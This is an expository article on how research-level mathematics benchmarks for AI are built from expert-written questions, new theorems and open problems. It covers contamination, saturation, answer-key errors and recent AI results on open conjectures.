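# Building research-level mathematics benchmarks from open problems in the published literature

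## What a mathematics benchmark measures and why builders turned to unsolved problems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different AI models under the same conditions to compare the results. In mathematics, each task, or item, consists of a question as the model receives it and a rule for marking the answer. The usual score is the share of items a model gets right. The marking rule matters as much as the question because it helps determine what the item measures. Proving that a number is correct is much harder than only returning it.

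Competition mathematics gives the simplest items. Every answer in the AIME, an American high-school competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark replies by exact match. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the AIME as a test set. Some competition questions cannot be marked this way. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, who run the evaluation platform MathArena, turned the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament into a test of 33 questions after leaving out those that called for a proof or a construction.

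MathArena's newer items come from research papers, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of each kind. In one, the model must find the largest possible area of the part of the boundary sphere where a harmonic function on the three-dimensional unit ball and its gradient both vanish. The answer is a single expression, and an LLM judge, meaning a language model that marks, compares or classifies, decides whether the model's expression equals the reference answer. In another, the model is told to try to prove that there is a finite non-commutative group of odd order in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. No such group exists, so any reply that claims a proof is wrong, and the judge needs no group theory to mark it. The last item concerns spheres touching a central sphere in twelve dimensions, and the model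 has to write a proof that a computer can check.

### How research questions differ from competition questions

People who write competition questions already know the solution, draw on a known syllabus and expect solvers to take a few hours at most. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) call contest questions an artificial domain. These eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already answered with a proof of about five pages or less. One question is whether a certain kind of symmetry group can be the fundamental group of a compact manifold with a particular covering space. A bare "yes" or "no" would show little, since a guess would be right half the time, so the answer needs an argument. Because there may be several correct proofs or counterexamples, a marker cannot compare a reply with a model answer line by line,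 and they relied on human experts to judge the replies.

Research questions are also seldom self-contained. A conjecture on the last page of a paper may depend on notation introduced on the first, and on definitions from other papers that its readers already know. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) observe in *ResearchMath-14K* that research mathematics has no pool of cleanly stated problems like those in textbooks and olympiad collections. A builder first has to write a statement of the problem that a specialist could attempt without the original paper.

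An open problem is a stated mathematical question with no known complete solution. In testing, its opposite is a known-answer question, whose author already has the correct answer. All ten *First Proof* questions were known-answer questions, though nobody had published the answers.

Neither kind covers all of research. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that much of the important work is finding the right question and building a framework for answering it. Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Hamilton a new way to deform them. A benchmark of well-posed questions measures the final stage, when the question and the framework are already in place.

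Lean, a programming language in which an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, provides an alternative to human markers for that stage. Its kernel, a small checking program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems, so authors don't have to define a prime number or a manifold themselves. Lean cannot check whether the statement in the code is the one the mathematician meant. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, makes this point about the most prominent Lean proof so far, for which experts still had to confirm what theorem the code proved.

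### How tests with known answers wore out

Known-answer tests fail in two ways. One is contamination, where the answer, or most of it, was in the model's training data. If someone posts worked solutions to a competition on a forum, a model later trained on that forum can return the right number without solving anything. According to *Soohak* (2026), researchers have documented contamination in widely used test sets drawn from contests, and scores on such sets can greatly overstate how well a model answers new questions.

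The other is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. The standard example is the MATH dataset, a set of 12,500 competition problems released in 2021. The best models at first scored roughly 7%, and *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports that frontier models score above 90%. When scores are near 100%, a gap of a point or two between models may reflect little more than mistakes in the answer key.

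The change was quick. On the launch page for the open-problem branch of *FrontierMath*, a family of tests from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the builders write that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. By the end of that year, according to Epoch's builders, AI systems were solving problems meant to be solvable only by top human experts, such as those in the original FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

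Models' scores kept rising even when the questions were new. MathArena retired its competition tests and moved to questions from recent papers, which its builders replace regularly to limit contamination. Within about a year, the top score still rose from a little under 20%, by GPT-5, to 80.6%, by GPT-6.1 Sol. Memorised answers probably explain little of this rise, because a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always consistent. In August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues changed their method again to favour questions that earlier papers had left open and a new paper had just settled. Builders can look for harder questions with known answers, but these are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce and answer only a few questions a year of the kind they wanted.

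### AI results on open problems in 2026

Meanwhile, AI systems began to solve open problems. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart? A square grid with spacing 1 gives about $2n$ pairs. A suitably rescaled grid gives a number that grows slightly faster than $n$, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so the maximum should be $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The model constructed arrangements, for infinitely many values of $n$, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta > 0$. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works.

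The Jacobian conjecture held that a map given by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a non-zero constant. On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The bibliography of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a formal verification by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz dated 20 July, and an explanation of the counterexample by the mathematician Terence Tao dated 21 July.

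OpenAI published results on ten more problems on 1 August and released hundreds of preprints at once in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analyse the October release in *On mass-produced math*. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The location of these zeros governs how evenly the prime numbers spread out. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reckons that this is probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

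Each result gained acceptance in a different way, which matters to anyone who wants to turn open problems into a test. A group of outside mathematicians checked the unit distance proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The Jacobian counterexample is a short list of polynomials, so a reader with algebra software can compute the determinant and confirm that two different points map to the same point. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, although its 17 million lines were too long for anyone to read in that time. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, explains that Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, some of them third-party, accepted the proof.

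### Why announcements are not a test

These results show that AI can solve important open problems, but not how often it does so. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, complains that most of the public evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Only successes reach the public, and companies often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems. OpenAI's model, for instance, solved the unit distance problem during a trial on "a collection of Erdős problems", but calculating a success rate would require its results on the rest of the collection. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the builders call the missing figure a "denominator". They also want to see whether a model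 ever invents new theory to solve a problem, since as of July 2026 even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques.

A list of open problems, fixed in advance and given to every model with the same budget of money or time, would supply that denominator. Adamczewski (2026) argues in *OEIS Open* that the main reason to choose open problems over hard puzzles with known answers is that they test directly whether AI can advance the frontier of a field. A secondary advantage is protection against contamination, since a complete solution cannot leak into the training data before one exists. Once someone publishes a proof, it may reach the next generation of models, and the problem then loses its value for testing them.

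The price is that the builder has no answer to mark against. With a known-answer question, someone did the hard mathematics before the test began, and marking is a matter of comparison. With an open problem the hard mathematics arrives in the model's reply, possibly wrong, possibly many pages long, and somebody or something has to decide whether it holds up. Builders have responded in five ways, and some of them keep the known answer after all:

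- Experts write questions whose answers they hold and have not published, as for FrontierMath and *First Proof*.
- Builders extract questions from theorems so new that the models under test are unlikely to have seen them, as MathArena does.
- Language-model agents or curators gather open problems in bulk from papers, surveys and problem lists, which yielded 14,056 problems for Son and colleagues and 12,151 records, some from outside mathematics, for *OpenFrontiers* (2026).
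- Mathematicians select a few open problems whose solution would be a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, and supply a checking program that tests whether a submitted object has the required property, the design Epoch AI chose for FrontierMath: Open Problems.
- Builders write open problems as Lean statements and let Lean check any proof, as in *FrontierMath Erdős*, *OEIS Open* and the growing library *Formal Conjectures* (2026).

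Much of the disagreement between these approaches concerns five questions. Is a problem still the one its author posed after a builder has rewritten it in self-contained English or in Lean? Is it still open when a model receives it, and is a correct answer new or a rediscovery of something in an old paper? Who can judge a written proof, given that experts are scarce and language models make mistakes? How can anyone state the difficulty of an unsolved problem, when a famous name and a long history of failed attempts are only indirect signs? And what can be inferred about a model from its solve rate, the share of items it solves within its budget, if some items may have no solution that the test could accept?

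## Questions written by experts who know the answers

A question with a known answer can be solved, so a model that fails it has failed at something possible, whereas failure on an open problem might mean only that no proof is within anyone's reach. Marking known-answer questions also takes almost no effort, and because every model is given the same questions, builders can compare this year's models with last year's.

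Answers that are quick to mark also make it practical to test models on the same question many times, which is useful because their answers often differ between attempts. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) had each of three models attempt 100 questions 20 times, for 6,000 attempts in total. By contrast, *First Proof*, by Abouzaid and colleagues, had just ten questions and needed human experts to judge the proofs.

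### Writing questions that models fail

FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 is the best-known test of this kind. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which cover most major branches of mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* places Tiers 1–3 between undergraduate problems and exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 at research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems by professional mathematicians, and warned in *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* that these could take experts weeks.

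Each answer must be something a program can compare with the correct one. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. The function may run for up to 30 seconds, and the model gets one point or none. Before submitting, the model can reason and run its own Python code within a limit of 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), but it must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. In some tests that Epoch AI ran by hand on chat websites, models could also search the web. Epoch AI considers this fair because the problems are not public and looking up papers is allowed.

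*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers more than a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI gathered its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. One mathematics question asks for the number of "natural cotransformations" between two functors built from the symmetric groups on four and seven letters. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short exact answer. To attract experts, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question they accepted. The prizes average $200 per question over the full set, excluding the cost of reviewers' time.

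Several frontier models first attempted each submitted question. A question went forward only if the models failed or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped its contributor improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final set, and a public review followed the release.

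This filter makes the first scores hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, o1 8.0% and o3-mini 13.4%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are partly by design, because the filter removed questions that existing models could answer.

The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as having failed, and the filter keeps the question. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the contributor, all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. These numbers are invented, but any test that selects questions on which models disagree with the author has the same effect, and reviewers then have to find the errors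 among the questions that remain.

### Secrecy and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Phan and colleagues published their questions but kept a private set to detect models that had overfitted to the public ones. Epoch AI released only twelve FrontierMath problems and bases its published scores on the rest.

OpenAI was the one large exception to the secrecy. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. It had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem holdout that Epoch AI was then finalising. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and it did not yet have that permission when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its model o3, and Epoch AI explained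 the terms of ownership and access only later.

Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI had funded it. According to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, most contractors seem to have believed that the questions would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted mistakes and said the organisation should have pushed harder for openness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on the material.

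Outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement, but the held-out problems allow a partial test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that by the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. If its models had learned those answers, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on those problems and 42% on the held-out ones in Tiers 1–3, but 25% and 55% respectively in Tier 4. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar Tier 4 result for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it did not.

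A leak would have pushed the Tier 4 gap the other way, so the gap is decent evidence against plain memorisation. The samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage. Epoch AI also later found faulty problems, and one group may have had a larger share of them than the other.

### Wrong answers in the answer keys

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. As a cross-check, several models made eight attempts at each question. In-house experts then made the decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, and a final reviewer settled the wording, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, and each is labelled with the kind of expertise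 needed to resolve it.

The figure of 1,143 includes revisions that changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in marking, so it is not a count of wrong answers. But wrong answers were common in mathematics. Among the mathematics questions that had not passed the first check, more than 92% of the statements were valid, while about 37% of the answers were wrong, so the experts made mistakes more often in their answers than in their questions.

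Models' scores rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected set, and by 30 to 40 on the questions whose statement or answer had changed. On those changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52% and moved from third place to first, although the order of the models on the full set stayed the same. Its calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28 on the same questions, partly because some confident, correct answers had been graded against a wrong key.

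The models' answers helped identify which answer keys experts should check. If a key contains a mistake that the models also make, their answers will match it and reviewers will have no reason to check it again.

FrontierMath had the same trouble. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in Tiers 1–4, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review it released a second version on 12 June:

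| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

In FrontierMath, 147 of 350 problems (42%) needed correction or removal, a surprisingly high rate for problems that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Epoch AI had already reported issues with two Tier 4 problems in January, in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, but nothing on this scale. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, because hardly anyone outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could check the problems. Humanity's Last Exam had public questions, and several readers had checked them and complained about errors before Zhai and colleagues began their work.

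### FrontierMath scores before and after the repair

Errors in the answer key may partly explain an earlier estimate that, at the time, seemed to reflect a limit of the models. In October 2025 a researcher at Epoch AI drew ten FrontierMath problems that GPT-5 had not solved and gave it 100 more attempts at each, for a total of 132 per problem. It solved none. Epoch AI also counted the problems that any model had solved in any run, and judged in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that this total would probably level off below 70%. If a third of the problems have fatal errors and models get no credit for them, no model can score much above 67%. The two figures are close, but this doesn't show that the unsolved problems were the faulty ones.

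On the original Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had reached 98%, which would correspond to 40 of the 41 private problems that remain in Tier 4. On 12 September the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

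The corrections explain at most roughly 24 of the 60 points in the rise from 38% to 98%, and better models account for most of the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% corresponds to 18 of the 48 private problems. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were among those 48, and it could not have scored on any of them, then it solved 18 of the 29 sound problems, or 62%.

Comparisons over time need the same care even when nobody has changed the questions. OpenAI's own FrontierMath results for o3 and o3-mini differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) or more computing time. OpenAI might also have tested on an earlier subset of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

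### One hundred questions from Leipzig

Benchmarks in Leipzig shows how quickly a new benchmark of this kind can stop being useful. Between 1 April and 15 May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 questions, most of them during a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. Contributors received no payment for their questions, but the institute paid for external participants' travel and accommodation and for the model calls.

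Each answer had to be unique, well-defined and "unguessable", meaning that a reader who made several guesses without working on the problem would have no realistic chance of getting it right. Answers could not be proofs, and the difficulty could not come from computation alone. Solutions could not depend on unpublished work, since a model might then fail merely because it had never seen the material. Many contributors found this last rule a nuisance and would have preferred to ask about their current research. One of the shorter questions is how many permutations of 20 numbers have exactly 30 inversions (pairs in the wrong order) and contain no four entries in the relative order 1324 or 2314.

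Five models attempted each draft question, and the contributor could continue only if at most three of them answered correctly. The contributor then had to write out a full solution. In several cases, writing it out exposed a mistake and changed the answer.

Stump and colleagues tested the finished set in four stages:

| Stage | Date (2026) | Models or configurations | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
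|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The fall from 41 to 16 took nine days and had little to do with better models. GPT-5.5 was the best model in both stages. It solved 44 questions with one attempt each, and 75 when one correct answer in 20 attempts was enough. Claude Opus 4.7 depended even more on repeated attempts. It solved 44 questions in the second stage, 19 of them in no more than three of its 20 attempts. The third stage introduced models that reason for longer, one of which could also search the web and run code. The fourth stage introduced new models, which left four questions unsolved in that stage. Weaker models had solved two of those four in the second stage, when they had 20 attempts.

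Tools also made a large difference. With web search but no code execution, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions and often used up its token budget on repeated searches. With code execution and a higher effort setting, it solved 90. A claim that a model "solves 90% of research-level questions" therefore means little without the number of attempts and the tools used.

The Leipzig group found errors in its own set as well. After a review by language models flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, the group revised 12 question statements and removed three questions. It later corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. We would expect such errors when a filter favours questions on which models disagree with the author. The group also rechecked the questions that were still unsolved after Stage 3, so a wrong key was more likely to be found if no model had matched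 it.

Stump and colleagues conclude that exercise-style questions based on public research have reached their limit for the best models but are still informative for weaker ones. In the September round, all nine configurations solved 31 questions and at least one solved 96, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ran without code execution, solved only 41. The scores will become harder to interpret because the questions have been public since June, though without their answers, and the papers behind many of them are entering the indexed literature. Stump and colleagues expect future models to do better for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and they treat the dated results, rather than any single overall score, as the finding.

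### What builders gain and lose by moving to open problems

The model that scored 98% on Tier 4 did far worse on unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open Erdős problems with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Open problems leave plenty of room for improvement, but this test can't rank the four models that scored zero. Questions with known answers do distinguish between the models, until scores approach the maximum.

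Expert-written sets stay small. Son and colleagues count 25 questions in Riemann-Bench and 439 in Soohak, against 14,056 in their own collection. Collecting a question that a mathematician has already published takes little effort compared with writing a new one, but judging a new solution to it can take a great deal of work unless a program can check it, as in FrontierMath: Open Problems.

Open problems have no answer key, so a benchmark built from them avoids the most common serious fault in the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which is an incorrect reference answer. However, the benchmark's statement of a problem may omit a condition given in the paper, or someone may have solved the problem years ago. Son and colleagues' own agents labelled 8.3% of their collection as already solved and could not determine the status of another 17.7%.

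Open problems have no known solutions to leak, so builders can publish them, and anyone can point out a mistake in a statement. FrontierMath had to keep most of its questions private, so outsiders had to trust both the organisation that held them and the company that paid for them.

Open problems may also last longer as a test, though nobody has run a benchmark of them long enough to be sure. FrontierMath's hardest tier was saturated 22 months after Epoch AI first announced the benchmark, and the Leipzig set went from 41 unsolved questions to one in less than five months. In both cases the author's ability limited the difficulty, since someone had to solve every question before models were tested on it. Open problems don't have this limit. They leave the benchmark one at a time as people or models solve them, so the builder has to keep track of new solutions.

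## Questions made from newly published theorems

A mathematician who publishes a theorem has already posed a question and found the answer, which are the laborious parts of writing an expert-level test. A benchmark builder can turn the theorem into a question and grade answers against the paper. Mathematicians post thousands of papers a month on the preprint server arXiv, so there is always material for a new edition of the benchmark.

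The approach needs little human labour. Each monthly edition of ArXivMath, MathArena's main test, has around 50 questions, and Dekoninck and colleagues spend about $100 on model calls and one day on human review to produce it. By comparison, the prizes alone for the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam came to $500,000.

### From a theorem to a question

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the conversion. The original theorem is about the Peisert graph, whose points are the elements of a finite field of size $q = p^{2t}$, where $p$ is a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. According to the theorem, the graph contains exactly $q(q-1)(q-5)/48$ triangles. A language model turned this into a question asking for the number of triangles as a function of $q$. The model being tested receives the question and the part of the paper before the theorem,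 and its answer must match the formula.

Most theorems can't be turned into questions this way. For example, Zhang and colleagues rejected a theorem that a certain constant is below 1/2. A model could answer "below 1", which is true but weaker, or "below 0.4", which a marker could check only by doing new mathematics. They also rejected theorems that prove an object exists without constructing it. Their program extracted 14,747 theorems from about 3,900 papers posted in 2022. A language model judged that 407 of these had a single exact answer, then removed the trivial ones. This left 280 questions, fewer than 2% of the theorems.

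Even the Peisert question is easier than it looks, because a model can answer it from older facts without the new theorem. Mathematicians knew before the paper appeared that every point in these graphs has $(q-1)/2$ neighbours, and that any two neighbouring points have $(q-5)/4$ neighbours in common. The product of these two numbers and $q$ counts every triangle six times, so dividing it by 6 gives the formula.

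### How MathArena builds ArXivMath

ArXivMath began with an edition for December 2025. In the original pipeline, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the automated steps:

1. It read the abstracts of the previous month's papers and drafted questions with one checkable answer, skipping abstracts that did not support one. Using only abstracts kept the questions close to each paper's main result. This produced about 200 drafts a month.
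2. It discarded drafts that nobody could answer without the paper.
3. It read the full paper and added any conditions missing from the abstract.
4. It checked the full paper for earlier work from which a solver could infer the answer, and discarded the question if it found any.
5. It discarded papers that mentioned using AI in the research, and papers whose authors had published nothing else in the field, since these were more likely to contain errors.
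6. A member of the team reviewed what was left. About 30 questions a month survived.

Reviewers rechecked the questions after models had answered them, because the answers sometimes exposed an ambiguity. They removed questions with serious faults but rarely reworded any, since a rewrite could favour models that had already seen the question.

Step 4 addresses the weakness of the Peisert question, which turned out to be common. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MathArena team reviewed 20 questions that had passed its initial filters and found six (30%) potentially answerable from prior work cited in the papers. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Giving the model the full paper lets it find such cases, which an abstract would seldom reveal. But the check covers only work that the paper cites, so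 it can miss an older result that its authors did not know about.

When Dekoninck and colleagues began to favour newly settled open questions in August 2026, they also rebuilt the pipeline. GPT-6 Astra now screens abstracts and rejects about 95% of papers. It reads the full source of the rest and extracts at most one question from each, with the passages that support the answer. In a separate step, the model must derive the answer from the question and passages without seeing the proposed answer. It also rechecks that the answer was not available from earlier work, and a person reviews the result. In the August edition, the answer to 25 of the 57 questions was a quantity that an earlier paper had described as unknown.

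Models can use Python and the mathematics software SageMath, but not the internet, where they could find the source paper. The team's current LLM judge matched the established marks on 99.65% of replies across all earlier editions.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96% on the August edition, 92% on September's and 90% on October's. It missed two questions in August, so it gave the right value for at least 23 of the 25 quantities that had recently been unknown. Monthly renewal did not prevent top scores from saturating, even after a redesign meant to raise the difficulty. The questions still separate weaker models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 46% in October.

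Because language models write the questions, a model might do better on questions from its own family. To test this, the team had three models each write 65 questions from the September papers. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model then each attempted all three sets in a separate run. The models ranked in the same order on every set, and Gemini 4 Argon did worst on the questions it had written.

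### False claims and formal proofs

A final answer does not show whether a model would recognise that its own proof had failed. BrokenArXiv tests this by asking models to prove false statements, like the one about groups of odd order. In early editions, the builders made these statements by altering true theorems. One paper had shown that a statement about convex sets in the plane is equivalent to a weak form of the axiom of choice, while the same statement in three dimensions is equivalent to a strictly stronger axiom. The altered version claimed equivalence to the weak form in every dimension from two upwards. Every model failed, and most proved the plane case and treated the higher dimensions as if they followed from it.

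Since August, each false statement has been an earlier conjecture or expectation that a new paper has refuted. A model earns three points for identifying the statement as false, two for stating that it has not fully proved the statement, one for changing the problem without saying so and none for treating the statement as true. A model that proposes a correction contradicting the true result earns at most one point.

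GPT-6.1 Sol led the September edition with 83%. In 106 replies, it rejected the false statement 55 times, admitted an incomplete proof 49 times and claimed a proof twice. A model that always replied that it could not find a proof would score 67%, well above Gemini 4 Argon's 51%, so the score reflects honesty more than mathematical insight. To check that GPT-6.1 Sol was not doubting everything, the team gave it the corresponding true statements. It claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 replies and rejected the statement in two. Across both tests, it got the truth value wrong four times, all on one question, where it relied on a well-known 1996 theorem to which the new paper gives a counterexample.

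ArXivLean requires a complete proof in Lean. A language model translates a result from a recent abstract into a Lean statement, and a human expert checks the translation. The model under test can run Lean, search its libraries and store lemmas for reuse. The Comparator tool then checks that the submission proves the original statement, not an altered one.

Some of these results have short proofs. In the March 2026 edition, five systems proved a result about functional equations using the same basic strategy, which starts by setting one variable to 1. None of them proved that every sufficiently large and dense connected Cayley graph, a graph built from a group, has a cycle that visits each vertex exactly once. The original proof fills nearly all of a 17-page paper. In spring 2026, the best score on ArXivLean was 17%, by GPT-5.5. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 25 of 53 statements (47%)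 and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 19 (36%), the reverse of their order on ArXivMath. With so few problems, a gap of six could easily be due to chance.

### Lemmas and templates

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) keeps the written proof, so its items don't need a final value. A program extracts lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a theorem, from one week's papers. A typical lemma, such as "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even," makes no sense on its own. GPT-5 reads everything in the paper before the lemma and collects the definitions, which here are $F(x) = F(1/x)$, $G(t) = F(e^t)$ and $H(t) = G(t) + 1$. A lemma in a research paper can be very easy, and with these definitions the proof of this one takes one line, because $G(-t) = F(e^{-t}) = F(e^t) = G(t)$.

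The pipeline drops lemmas that still depend on the rest of the paper and lemmas that carry a citation, since the paper is probably only recalling a known result. In the February 2026 edition, 358 of 677 lemmas remained, a far higher share than in RealMath. Mathematicians checked a sample of earlier lemmas and agreed with GPT-5 on 90% of those it had judged self-contained.

The marking is the weak point, because an LLM judge has to decide whether a whole proof is correct. In the April 2026 edition, GPT-5.5 accepted 41% of its own proofs, while Gemini 3.1 accepted 66% of the same proofs and 69% of its own. Peyronnet and colleagues report the figure from the strictest judge. For the 2025 edition, mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs and confirmed between 67% and 83% of those the judges had accepted, depending on the model. Nobody has yet done this for the 2026 editions. The best score rose from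 12% to 30% and then 41% over three editions, but each edition used different lemmas and the last used a different judge.

*EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids LLM judges by keeping only results that a computer can evaluate. One language model rewrites a theorem as a template with adjustable parameters, and another writes a Python script that chooses values and calculates the answer. In a template from a 2025 paper on Cayley graphs, setting $n = 181$ gives $2^{180} \times 180!$, a number with 384 digits. A new value of $n$ gives a new question, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The algebra library SymPy checks whether the tested model's answer is equivalent to the script's. Experts re-derived the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions, and 98 of their answers matched the script's.

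Ma and colleagues excluded pure existence proofs. They also told the template writer to avoid questions that a solver could answer by substituting numbers into the paper's formula, and allowed it to add irrelevant conditions. As a result, the questions test whether a model can apply a theorem at least as much as whether it can discover one. When models received the theorem with the relevant excerpts, their scores rose only slightly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the builders also lowered the scores by removing every question that all of their screening models had solved.

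| Benchmark | Edition or source papers | Size | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMath, mathematics papers | 2022 and 2024–25 papers | 633 questions | o3 | 49% |
| LemmaBench | August 2025 | about 240 lemmas | GPT-5 | 12% |
| LemmaBench | February 2026 | 358 lemmas | GPT-5 | 30% |
| LemmaBench | April 2026 | 120 lemmas | GPT-5.5 | 41% |
| EternalMath | about 400 recent papers | 891 templates | GPT-5.2 | 49% |
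| ArXivMath | August–October 2026 | 157 questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | 90–96% |
| BrokenArXiv | August–October 2026 | 163 statements | GPT-6.1 Sol | 80–86% |
| ArXivLean | September 2026 | 53 statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47% |

The scores for RealMath and EternalMath come from models that are now well behind the best, so they say little about current ability.

### What the conversion loses

A question from the first edition of ArXivMath concerns directed graphs in which each vertex has at most four arrows and no two vertices point at each other. It asks what fraction of the vertices must be deleted, in the worst case, to break every directed cycle. The final answer, 3/7, leaves out the proof, which needs both a graph that requires this many deletions and an argument that no graph requires more.

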